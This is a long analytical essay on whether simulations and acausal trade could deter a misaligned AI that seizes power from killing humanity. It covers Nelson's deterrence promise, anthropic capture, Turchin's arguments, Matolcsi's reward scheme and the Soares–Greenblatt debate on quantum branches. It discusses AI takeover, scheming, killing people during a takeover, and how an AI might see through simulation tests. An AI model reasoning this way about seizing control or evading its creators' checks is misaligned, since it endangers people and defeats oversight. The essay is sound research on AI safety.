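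Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer way to trust Bob, and his robot can't tell which way she has chosen. Suppose she can keep her money somewhere that earns each of them only 10 if the robot cooperates, but limits her loss and Bob's gain to 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she will choose the safer option after simulating it, which is worse for Bob. At 88 per cent, trusting the robot fully is worth about 6 to her, which is more than the simulation costs. In equilibrium, Bob uses the robot that cooperates 88 per cent of the time with probability 92 per cent, and one that always defects with probability 8 per cent. Alice gains about 3.4 on average. Unlike Bob's robot, creators would know which option the agent had chosen, because they see everything it does.

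Learning only the odds also has an advantage. If the business partner in the earlier example picks her password at random, a simulator who knows only the odds can't steal her money, so the partnership can go ahead.

### Agents who watch themselves being simulated

In the games so far, only one player can simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, both players watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. They face a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twins who robbed a bank: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for a player who defects alone. Only the real agents' choices affect these payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about the real payoffs.

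A single simulation doesn't get the agents to cooperate. Agents who have seen the simulation know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other, so they defect. Agents who haven't seen it know that they are simulated and that the real agents will defect whatever they do.

The paper therefore lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. To end this chain, the device has a 1 per cent chance of not running a simulation each time it is asked to. The agents at the deepest level act without seeing anything. The pair above them sees what they did and then acts, and this continues up to the real agents, who see the whole history.

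This is like playing the same game repeatedly without knowing which round is the last. The deepest simulation is the first round, and the real interaction is the last. Only the last round counts. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, round k is the last with probability 0.99^(k−1) × 0.01. An ordinary repeated game in which future payoffs lose 1 per cent of their value per round gives round k the same weight, once the weights are scaled to add up to one. Any pair of strategies therefore yields the same average payoffs in both games, so both have the same equilibria.

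Cooperation can be an equilibrium because an agent that defects is probably being watched. Suppose that both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a deeper level, and defect if they have. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of being real, whether it has watched no simulations or fifty. If it defects, it gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff will be 2. Defecting is therefore worth

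0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03

on average, while cooperating is worth 3. With these payoffs, cooperation would remain an equilibrium as long as the device refused no more than a third of the time.

This reasoning avoids two disputes from earlier in the report. It works for an agent that follows causal decision theory, because a simulated agent's choice causes the agents above it to respond. The choice between self-sampling and self-indication also doesn't matter, provided that the reference class for self-sampling includes only agents with the same evidence. Before it acts, an agent knows how many levels are below it, and there is at most one level where the agents see that number.

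The equivalence also means that folk theorems carry over. If the device is unlikely enough to refuse, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Some of these equilibria are unfair. For example, one player could threaten to stop cooperating unless the other lets it defect whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by ten. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. According to the paper, people are likely to use such a device only if all of them think they will gain from it, since they would have to hand their decisions over to agents that the device can simulate.

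A known limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device can never run more than 50 levels, an agent that has watched 50 knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched 49 is either real or watched by agents who will defect anyway, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies to every lower number. The device may have a limit, but cooperation requires that the agents cannot tell when they have reached it.

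### Can the players do without a shared device?

The recursive device simulates both players and shows them the same result. Creators and their simulated agents have no such device, and neither do civilisations that can't communicate, so each would have to run its own simulations. In earlier work, programs play on people's behalf and can read one another's code. If each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two programs with the same purpose but slightly different code would defect against each other.

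A more robust program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one cooperates without simulating, so the process eventually stops. With three players it may not stop, because each program simulates the other two, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations could grow without end.

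Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation the programs run, so they all stop together, and the resulting game again resembles a repeated one. Cooper et al. prove a folk theorem for these programs, which in effect build the joint simulation device for themselves. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome available to programs that compare their code. Such programs can still reach some cooperative outcomes, including in three-player games. Civilisations that have never been in contact would have no obvious way to agree on a random sequence.

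### Do these results apply to creators?

The theorem about trust games applies most directly to engineers who test an AI system before releasing it. They are in Alice's position because they must decide whether to trust the system and can simulate it first. Both the engineers and the released system may benefit, but the engineers only test the simulated copy and do not trade with it.

In a trade for planets, the roles are reversed, because the agent has to trust the creators but only the creators can simulate anyone. The model also assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it sees. Once the creators have watched an agent comply and can gain nothing more from it, their best reply is to keep the planets. The theorem therefore doesn't show that they have any reason to hand over the planets.

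The players in these games also know each other's payoffs. Alice works out how often to simulate Bobble from what it would gain by defecting. If that gain were $250,000 instead of $150,000, trusting Bobble without simulating it one time in six would make defecting worth about $41,700 to Bobble, more than the $25,000 it gets by cooperating. Bobble would always defect, and Alice would lose $22,500 on average. An agent inside a simulation knows far less about its creators than these players know about each other. Agents using the recursive device know what the world is like and are unsure only of their own place in it, whereas people who learnt that they were simulated would still have to find out who was simulating them and why.

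The simulation may also be inaccurate. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Small errors may matter a great deal, since *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first player's choice removes the advantage of moving first. Creators who want to influence an AI in another branch of history have no access to its code. They can simulate many plausible AIs and see what most of them do, but this doesn't show what one particular AI chooses.

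The simulated agents must also be unable to tell that they are simulated, which is easy to arrange for simple tasks. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* imagines two people who each want to give to charity only if the other does. They send programs to a trusted third party, who runs the simulations and donates the amounts the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they cannot tell which level they are on. If the programs had to donate through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. An AI deciding what to do with a planet would be much harder to fool, because it could inspect a whole world.

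The recursive game resembles Davidson's proposal that civilisations reward the simulated civilisations that reward their own simulations. But in the recursive game, the same programs run at every level, and agents at every level care about the same real payoffs. Davidson's civilisations would have their own resources and goals, and might differ too much for one civilisation's conduct to show what another would do. Nobody has proved that they would cooperate despite these differences.

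## Could a promise to run simulations restrain an AI that is not simulated?

In 2007, Rolf Nelson turned indirect trade into a concrete proposal when he described a plan for "AI deterrence" on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) calls Nelson's plan the most explicit proposal to control a future AI by sending it a message now.

Nelson imagines two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. This AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing machinery, which will kill everyone. Nelson supposes that nobody can make the first future more likely, and asks what someone in 2007 could do for the people in the second.

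His answer is to promise publicly that if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. The copy will run until it has to decide whether to destroy humanity. He will shut it down if it goes ahead, and let it finish its calculation if it rewrites itself to be friendly. A real rogue AI will have read the promise on the internet and won't know whether it is the original or the copy.

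Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the calculation if it takes the Earth and a 90 per cent chance if it leaves people alone, and that a copy that leaves people alone is certain to finish. If s is its probability of being the copy, it should leave people alone if

s + 0.9(1 − s) > 0.99(1 − s)

which is true once s is above about 8 per cent. So little is enough because the AI wants only one finished calculation, and a calculation done in a simulation is as good as any other. The same promise would do much less to restrain an AI that wanted to cover the real universe with paperclips.

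### The Open Promise and its weaknesses

Nelson proposed a more general version, the Open Promise, on his blog in November 2007. People who make it promise that, once advanced AI arrives, they will ask an AI which promise would have been best to make, and then keep that one. They must be able to keep it without having prepared for it, using no more than about 0.00001 of the resources they have by then, and without doing anything that people at the time consider blatantly unethical. Committing to it in advance must also improve humanity's prospects by a factor of at least 0.00001, for example by lowering the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent. If no promise meets these conditions, they don't have to do anything.

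This means people in 2007 don't have to design the best offer, but a rogue AI has to work out the terms itself. Turchin also sees weaknesses in the original promise, because a rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI in 2050, that a friendly AI could model it, or that anyone will build a friendly AI at all.

Nelson made his own lists of ways deterrence could fail. According to the first, from December 2007, an AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations. Its makers might give it the axiom that its world is real, because they believe this of their own, or it might evolve the axiom because the belief was useful. It might also have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson calls it irrational for an AI to ignore the possibility that it is simulated, since AIs in its position would do better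 on average if they took the possibility seriously, but an irrational AI could still kill people.

The 2012 list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, adds problems on the creators' side. Perhaps nobody will bother to run the simulations, even if they take few resources. A simulated rogue AI might escape and cause a catastrophe, or later ethical rules might forbid creating such a mind. If the promise was vague, people might keep it in a trivial and convenient way that deters nobody, and the Open Promise seems especially vulnerable to this.

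Nelson also thinks that some AIs may be unable to consider the offer. His example is AIXItl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent, which can't act sensibly if it knows of computers as powerful as itself. Other AIs might think of so many possible reasons for someone to simulate them that they give this one little weight. He observes that people never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and whatever explains this may apply to other intelligent agents too. He guesses that Elga, who argued that Dr. Evil should surrender to avoid the risk of torture, would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place. Nelson considers the chance of success small but not negligible, and thinks the plan might be worth attempting because so much is at stake.

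### Restraint by belief alone

Bostrom named a related idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum defines it as a method of capability control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to act in ways its creators will reward. Capability control means limiting what an AI does without changing what it wants. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) explains that Bostrom has in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. Such an AI gains little by seizing the universe and could lose everything if its creators switch it off.

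Anthropic capture requires only that an AI thinks it may have creators and has a view about what they want, so nobody needs to have made a promise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same term for a danger to AI systems that people train to predict data. A hostile superintelligence in the future might run many simulations of such a system to influence its predictions. If the system gives a high prior probability to its training data having come from a simulation, its users may be unable to remove this belief by changing the situation they ask it to predict. The paper suggests they would need some way to inspect the system's reasoning.

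*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares belief in creators to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing. But the belief may fade if the creators never seem to intervene. Suppose an AI is initially 50 per cent confident that it has creators who have a 10 per cent chance of intervening each year. After twenty years without an intervention, its confidence falls to 0.9²⁰/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 11 per cent.

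An AI that believes it has creators still has to work out what they want. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes an answer in Simulation Theology, a worldview for AI systems. It holds that the simulation exists to develop humanity, so an AI should expect its creators to reward it for protecting people and should see its own survival as tied to humanity's. Unlike Nelson's promise, this proposal does nothing to make the belief true, so a clever AI may examine the belief and reject it.

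Turchin tries to supply both a belief and reasons for it. He addresses his message to what he calls a Young AI, one that has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, and offers it about 40 arguments for preserving humanity. One of them strengthens Nelson's plan. A friendly AI with the resources of a galaxy could simulate every plausible design of rogue AI, in such numbers that the simulated ones outnumber the free ones. It need not be an AI that people on Earth have built, because one anywhere in the universe would do. Turchin expects it to outspend any rogue AI that tries to compete by making simulations of its own, since a rogue AI can protect itself much more cheaply by treating people well. (He also asks friendly AIs to punish the rogue AIs that don't, which makes his offer partly a threat.)

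He estimates the benefit by multiplying three probabilities: at least 0.5 that the AI is simulated, at least 0.1 that the simulation is a test of its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is mainly about whether it harms its makers. The product is 0.5 per cent. He thinks that treating people well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so he calculates a gain of at least 5,000 times what the AI gives up.

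The two sides of this comparison match only if losing its place in a simulation is as bad for an AI as losing the real universe. That may be nearly true of an AI that just wants to survive, but an AI that wants real planets loses none when someone switches off its simulation. In a comment on an early draft, Donald Hobson similarly objected that an AI that values only what happens in the real world will act as if it is real even if it suspects otherwise. Turchin replies that alien AIs might be watching a real AI and would distrust it if it treated its makers badly. He adds that makers test most AIs in simulations before releasing them, so an AI that fails the test will never act in the real world.

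### Matolcsi's scheme

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* deals with Hobson's objection more directly, because the creators pay outside the simulation. The scheme has five steps:

1. A civilisation succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence, spreads through a large part of its universe, and spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI.
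2. In some of these simulations, an AI seizes power. It is clever enough to take over a world but not to see through the simulation.
3. The creators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, and to alter its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out.
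4. The creators' own superintelligences check that neither the AI nor its successors will ever harm these people. If the AI passes, the creators reveal themselves and give it ten planets.
5. An unsimulated AI that has seized power can't tell that it isn't in such a simulation, so it makes the same change to its code.

After making the change, the AI is free to conquer the rest of its universe. The change is permanent, so it doesn't matter if the AI's belief in creators later fades, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* warns may happen. If the AI starts large-scale space colonisation before making the change, Matolcsi counts that as testing whether it is simulated. He admits that the AI may find it hard to alter its own goals reliably, since this amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself, and he lets it take as long as it needs.

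An AI with bounded goals, such as its own survival, gets better terms if it hands over power. This could encourage AIs to seize power, because an AI that never does so has nothing to give back. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for a capable AI that deliberately decides not to scheme and lets people train its goals away. Under this rule, the creators save a copy of the AI from before the training, revive the copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power and then gave it up.

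Matolcsi thinks the AI could work out what its creators want without a precise statement of human values. In training, it learnt to predict which actions people would approve of, and predicting what its creators want is a harder task of the same kind. He thinks the AI would naturally suspect that the descendants of a civilisation like ours were simulating it, since they would be particularly interested in this moment in history.

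### The cost of delay

In the running example, an AI that spares a planet loses only that planet. Matolcsi considers a larger loss. The fastest way to settle the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that leaves people alive may have to start more slowly, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach in the meantime.

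Matolcsi takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculates that delaying expansion by a year would put about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars, so ten planets would not make up for the loss if the AI cared about those stars. The loss could be greater if aliens are expanding towards us. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least a hundred million light years away, since otherwise someone would already have conquered the Earth, and concludes that a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million.

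This bound looks slightly too low. If aliens surround us at that distance, and they and the AI set out at the same time, travelling at nearly the speed of light, they meet 50 million light years from Earth. If the AI starts a year late, they meet half a light year closer. The delay reduces the distance the AI covers by one part in a hundred million, and the volume by about three parts in a hundred million.

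Matolcsi would have creators ask how much a simulated AI expects to lose by the delay and pay it significantly more. How much they need to pay in total depends on the probability p that the AI gives to such creators before taking its own existence as evidence. Under the shared rule from earlier, total rewards must exceed (1 − p)/p times the cost. If the creators always pay and have a universe as large as the AI's, a year's delay requires at least these shares of their resources:

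| Probability of such creators | Without aliens (Ord's figure) | With aliens (Matolcsi's bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 1% | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 1 million |

Matolcsi believes that enough people care about their friends and families to contribute some fraction of a ten-millionth of humanity's later resources. Even a full ten-millionth would not be enough for the last case in the table. If the resources needed with aliens are three times his bound, a ten-millionth would also be too little at 10 per cent.

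The delay may be much shorter than a year. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month. At Ord's rate, the loss from a month's delay is one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi adds that a sensible AI might want time to think before sending out probes that it could lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars.

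### Failures that Matolcsi admits

An AI may gain far more from killing people during its takeover than from any reward for sparing them. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent confident that it is simulated, and that if it is, killing half of humanity would lose it five of the ten planets it could get as a reward. If it is real, the killing raises its chance of winning a universe of ten billion planets by one percentage point, which is worth 100 million planets. On average, it loses 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 planets and gains 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000. Matolcsi expects that such an AI would not attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to power. His scheme mostly protects people who are still alive once the AI is secure.

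An AI might also refuse to give up a planet it can see for the sake of creators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude could not carry out a complicated plot to take over the world. But he acknowledges that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously, and AI systems might be like them.

Some AIs may have goals that no decent creator would reward. Matolcsi thinks this is more likely than an AI that is always miserable, because AI systems learn from human data and may end up with strong preferences about people. Such an AI might want to do something to the people in its world that its creators can't allow. It might also lose interest in them if it learned that they were actors or had no experiences. The creators could offer it a substitute reward, and they could also offer a much larger reward for giving up the worst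 of its plans. If no compromise is possible, the AI has little reason to cooperate even if it is sure it is simulated.

The AI also has to decide which possible creators to please. If it can imagine many kinds of creator with different aims, it may ignore them all or obey whichever seems most likely. Matolcsi can't rule this out, but doubts that many candidates are as plausible as a successful humanity.

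He is less worried that the AI will discover it is in a simulation, because the simulation's creators can interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts, and the AI can't know what kinds of computer exist outside or whether physics is the same there.

The scheme also depends on some civilisations solving the alignment problem, and the AI might calculate that hardly any do. The creators could run more simulations to make up for this, and Matolcsi suggests making some of the simulated societies even less coordinated than ours. An AI among incompetent people would then have reason to suspect that more competent ones exist elsewhere. The creators could also simulate universes much smaller than their own, so an AI would think a tiny share of the world outside might be worth more than everything it can see.

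### Simulations with altered logic

An AI might go further and find what looks like a proof that people in a world like ours always lose. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) responds to this possibility. Creators can't change mathematical truths, but they can edit simulated minds so that none of them thinks of certain parts of mathematics, and control what those minds observe so that false beliefs about mathematics keep leading to correct predictions. If one of them notices an inconsistency, the creators rewind the simulation and remove the thought.

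The creators use this power to make some agent believe that it rules its universe and that a rival is logically impossible. In one of the essay's examples, the rulers are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered magic and think they have a mathematical proof that magic must exist. If the rulers treat weaker beings kindly, the creators reveal the truth and give them resources outside the simulation. If the rulers are cruel, the creators withhold the reward but don't punish them. The creators also have a selfish reason not to be too harsh, since they might be in such a test themselves. A real AI that knew of these tests could never be sure that its proof of human defeat was sound. The essay's author hopes that it would therefore spend 0.0000001 per cent of the universe on being kind to people.

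In the comments, Matolcsi objected that an AI that can't trust logic has no way to work out what its creators want. They might care about kindness to weaker agents, or they might be crystal people who want nobody to break rocks. The author replied that the universe is big enough for the AI to be kind to every weaker agent, including humans and insects. Matolcsi answered that it would not be big enough if "agent" could mean almost anything, or if agents who don't exist yet counted. An AI could normally favour simpler guesses about its creators, but he didn't see why that rule would hold in a world with different logic.

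Another commenter doubted that a powerful civilisation would have any reason to run such tests once it had solved the alignment problem. The author suggested that people in any conflict might run them if they feared losing completely.

I think Matolcsi's objection is more serious. Altered logic makes it harder for an AI to dismiss its creators, but it does so by weakening the reasoning that would lead the AI to protect humans in particular. He would begin with deals between the possible winners of the current AI race, in branches of history that separated around the release of ChatGPT. Only later would he try to include stranger parties. He said he would now write many things in his post differently but still mostly stood by it.

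### Would a real AI respond?

No AI has yet been in a position to accept or refuse such an offer, so the evidence consists of arguments and guesses. Redwood Research puts the probability that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the probability that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 per cent that such a motive exists and is enough. Simulations are only one possible source of the motive, since the AI might also care slightly about people for their own sake or expect aliens to reward it for keeping them alive. Redwood gives no separate figure for simulations, but points out that they could influence AIs that reason too simply for acausal trade.

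A small motive could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a large loss. Several AIs racing one another might each fear losing a large share of the universe by slowing down. An AI might also accept that sparing people was worthwhile but never get round to it, just as human organisations rarely act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. Redwood considers this last failure plausible but unlikely.

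A small motive might not protect the Earth either. The AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Redwood estimates that preserving people only as software might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving the Earth would take up to a billionth. Matolcsi offers the AI a smaller reward for software copies, which gives it a reason to do more than keep people as software.

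Redwood guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. These figures include deaths during the takeover, which the promise of a reward would do little to prevent.

One reader of the post, who shared many of its intuitions, was far less hopeful. He put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that to possible dealings with aliens. He gave only about 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches of history. He reasoned that if an AI kills us, our defeat was probably close to inevitable, so people would survive in too few branches to have much to offer.

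## Could the civilisations that survive afford the price?

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that no decision theory will get humanity a share of the future once an AI with other goals has taken over. Some people had hoped that an AI using functional or updateless decision theory would leave us a few stars, because such agents tend to cooperate. Soares answered that they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. An AI that wants paperclips would leave us stars only if someone made sure it got more paperclips by doing so.

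### Paying an AI out of its own universe

Under one plan that Soares examined, the AI would give humans half of the reachable universe. The humans would use their half to run many copies of the AI, and would give 1 per cent of the universe as a reward to copies that had also handed over half. An AI that hands over half would keep 0.5 of a universe of paperclips and gain 0.01, for a total of 0.51, so it would do better to take everything and get 1. Running more copies doesn't help, since an AI that counts paperclips cares only about the total reward.

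A larger reward doesn't help either. If the AI hands over a share h of the universe and gets back r, it ends up with 1 − h + r. The humans have only h to give, so r can't be larger than h, and the AI can't end up with more than the one universe it could have taken.

The scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* avoids this problem because the planets given to the AI come from worlds where humans kept control. Suppose an AI can reach ten billion planets, and surviving civilisations offer it ten planets for sparing one. If survivors are as common as failed civilisations, the AI gives up a ten-billionth of its universe and receives ten times as much elsewhere. If survivors are only a tenth as common, their ten planets are worth one planet to it on average, and it gains nothing. The number of planets survivors must offer therefore depends on how common they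 are.

Soares at first misread the proposal as another demand for most of the universe. He objected that if humans survive in only one of every billion branches of history, everything they own would not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the AI would give up only what was needed to leave people alive. In Greenblatt's version, the AI loses less than a hundred-millionth of its own universe and gains a millionth of another. Soares withdrew the objection but still doubted that survivors could offer even this much.

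### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares's doubt concerns quantum events, which on the many-worlds view of physics split history into branches. An event with even odds produces two branches, each with half the weight of the original. If our survival would have required 75 such events to all go differently, the surviving branches have only 2⁻⁷⁵ times the weight of the failing ones. Soares said the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for the losers, even if they paid with everything they had.

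Soares's figure of 75 events is slightly low by his own estimate. In 2022 he put a star at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, which is close to 2⁻⁸⁰, so the limit would be about 80 events. At 75, survivors who gave up everything could still buy about 26 stars. Toby Ord's figures from the previous section imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, and with a hundred billion stars in each, the limit would be about 70 events. Soares's 75 lies between the two, and since every further event halves what survivors can offer, a few events either way don't affect his argument.

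A star may be the wrong thing to price, however. Matolcsi asks only for a planet, but the delay to the AI's expansion could cost it much more than a star. The table uses the costs of delay from the previous section. It gives the approximate number of even-odds events at which survivors could just afford each item, first if they pay with everything and then if they pay a ten-millionth of their resources. (Matolcsi thinks it would be quite easy to raise some fraction of a ten-millionth.)

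| What the AI gives up | Share of its universe | Survivors pay everything | Survivors pay a ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 events | 56 events |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | 36 events | 13 events |
| A year's delay, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 32 events | 9 events |
| A year's delay, with aliens | 1 in 100 million | 27 events | 3 events |

If the AI cares about delay, the trade fails long before 75 events. But a payment below the AI's full price might still buy something. Soares suggests that an AI might toss quantum coins and let humanity survive in only a tiny fraction of branches. An AI that received a thousandth of its price could spare humanity in one branch in a thousand.

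Soares later explained that 75 was only the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star, not his estimate of how far we are from safety. He thinks we may be much further away than that.

### A 20 per cent chance is not 20 per cent of branches

Many people who work on AI think humanity has a reasonable chance of keeping control. Soares warns that someone who puts this chance at 20 per cent need not believe that 20 per cent of branches survive. She may be unsure how hard it is to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. She might give 20 per cent to its being so easy that nearly every branch survives, and 80 per cent to its being so hard that hardly any does. There would then be plenty of survivors only if almost nobody needed rescuing, and if alignment is hard, almost nobody would be left to provide the resources for a rescue that nearly everyone needs.

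Whether this ruins the trade depends on what the AI knows when it decides. If it uses UDT and is as unsure as she is, it should weigh both cases when choosing its policy. The hard case is four times as likely as the easy one (0.8 against 0.2), so the AI should spare people if survivors in the easy case would give it more than four times what it would lose by sparing people in the hard case. If the AI first works out that alignment was hard and ranks its options given that, it should ignore the offer. One commenter on the proposal argued that the AI couldn't know this without gathering evidence about how intelligent humans are, so creators could require it to commit itself before gathering that evidence. Another replied that superintelligences trading acausally can take as long as they like to work things out.

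The survivors face the same difficulty from the other side. If alignment is easy, they will learn that hardly any civilisation failed, and that they are being asked to give up resources for victims in a world that could never have existed. A civilisation that follows UDT might do so anyway, as it would after losing the coin toss in Dai's example, but one that cares only about the real world would not.

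A commenter who had followed the exchange between Soares and Greenblatt thought many agents would accept deals of this kind, because an agent that trades only with parties it knows to exist misses good offers from parties that were merely likely to exist. On this view, the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ is irrelevant, and an AI should go by the chance that humans seemed to have before anyone knew the facts. The commenter guessed that if humanity lost control and had no way to survive that took fewer resources, there was a 30 per cent chance that some form of insurance trade would save it to a substantial extent.

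### How far back should one count?

Matolcsi sees no reason to count branches from the present. The survivors in his scheme must be similar enough to us that his writing the proposal is evidence that they would write one too, but their history might have separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares agrees that an earlier starting point helps. He thinks 75 events would very likely be enough if we go back 50 years, because quantum events can change which people are born. He thinks it would very likely be too late if we start when people can already hear the AI's factories approaching. If we are going to lose and the branches separate from ours today, his best guess is that more than 75 events would have to change, though he says he hasn't thought about it in detail.

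Matolcsi thinks the world is more chaotic than that, even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt the development of computer chips, or someone could persuade the president of El Salvador to legalise experiments with designer babies. Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argue that Soares's figure doesn't fit with his choice of career. If quantum events can change our chances by only one part in 2⁷⁵, nobody's work on AI safety can make much difference, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

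Greenblatt puts numbers on this argument. He supposes that Soares is 35, and that without him the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like Soares was born, so changing one event can reduce the risk by that much. For a branch only ten years old, he supposes that ten events could spare Soares a week of illness. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the reduction is roughly one in ten trillion. Both reductions are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

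These are averages over everything we don't know, a weakness Greenblatt partly acknowledges. Soares may do a lot of good if the outcome is close and none if it isn't. Soares replies that his reason to work comes from the worlds where his choices matter, even if ours turns out not to be one of them. This seems right, so we can infer little from his career about how many branches survive when ours fails.

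Even if Greenblatt's figure is right, the survivors might be too poor to pay. If one branch in ten billion survives, a month's delay would take a sixth of everything the survivors own, and a year's delay would take twice what they have. Greenblatt says that survival this rare would be rough for trade.

### Do distant rescuers have too many people to save?

Soares sees a further problem with looking to branches that separated from ours earlier. People whose branch separated last week would care about us almost as much as they care about themselves, but if we die, nearly all of them die too. Branches that separated long ago include more survivors, but those survivors have far more doomed populations to look after and may prefer the ones most like themselves. He thinks people are very particular about who counts as the same person, and gives the example of a friend who lost a quantum coin toss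 for a treat and was sad that somebody else, the friend's counterpart in the other branch, would eat it.

Matolcsi answers that distant survivors are also spread over many branches, so what matters is the ratio of survivors to victims, not the number of victims. The same reply applies to Soares's point that different AIs will want different things, such as giant gold obelisks, and that survivors won't know which to pay for. Suppose a thousand kinds of hostile AI are equally common, and each surviving civilisation picks one kind at random to pay. Each kind is responsible for a thousandth of the failures and receives a thousandth of the payments, so it gets as much per failure as if it were the only kind.

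Soares supposes that one branch in a billion contains a highly competent civilisation and those in all the others fail. Each competent civilisation could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of about a billion failed civilisations, then spend a millionth of its resources on saving it. This averages 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe per failed civilisation. Soares estimates that this is a billion stars, but a month's delay would lose much more.

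He then objected that the rescuers couldn't distinguish the civilisations that really died from all those that might plausibly have existed. If they were uncertain by a factor of 2⁵⁰, most of their payments would go to AIs that never existed. Multiplied by the factor of 2³⁰ for the rarity of survivors, this gives 2⁸⁰, which corresponds to the 80 events at which they can't buy a star. He thought the uncertainty might easily be a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

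This is the argument about simulated worlds from an earlier section. Matolcsi replied that the AI can't pick out the real civilisations either. He and Soares could not settle the disagreement in public, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares changed his mind while they were drafting the terms, so they didn't need the judges. He accepted that AIs as a group end up with more if they take such offers, as long as none of them can tell whether it is real and the simulated AIs' values don't differ predictably from those of the real ones. He also accepted that creators could avoid the problem by finding and using real alien species about to lose control of an AI, instead of invented ones.

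Another commenter still thought Soares's original argument was correct, because a perfect reasoner would notice that physics would hardly ever produce the worlds that creators invent. Soares agreed that this could make a superintelligence hard to fool, but thought it made little difference if creators could use real aliens. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the amount survivors can offer again depends on how rare they are and how much they want to give.

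### An insurance pool for civilisations

The surviving civilisations need not be human. Greenblatt conservatively guesses that evolved species control 1 per cent of all resources and would spend a millionth of that on saving others like themselves. This comes to a hundred-millionth of a universe for each universe. That is 50 times what the AI would lose from a year's delay if there were no aliens, but it only just equals Matolcsi's bound if aliens are expanding towards the AI.

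Soares doubts that humans survive in even 1 per cent of branches going back 12,000 years, but he is willing to assume that rate for evolved life in general. He questions why successful aliens would spend resources on foolish strangers when they could help their own relatives. Greenblatt conceded that the case for helping one's own species is clearer, but argued that strangers could have a selfish reason to help, because no civilisation knows in advance whether it will succeed.

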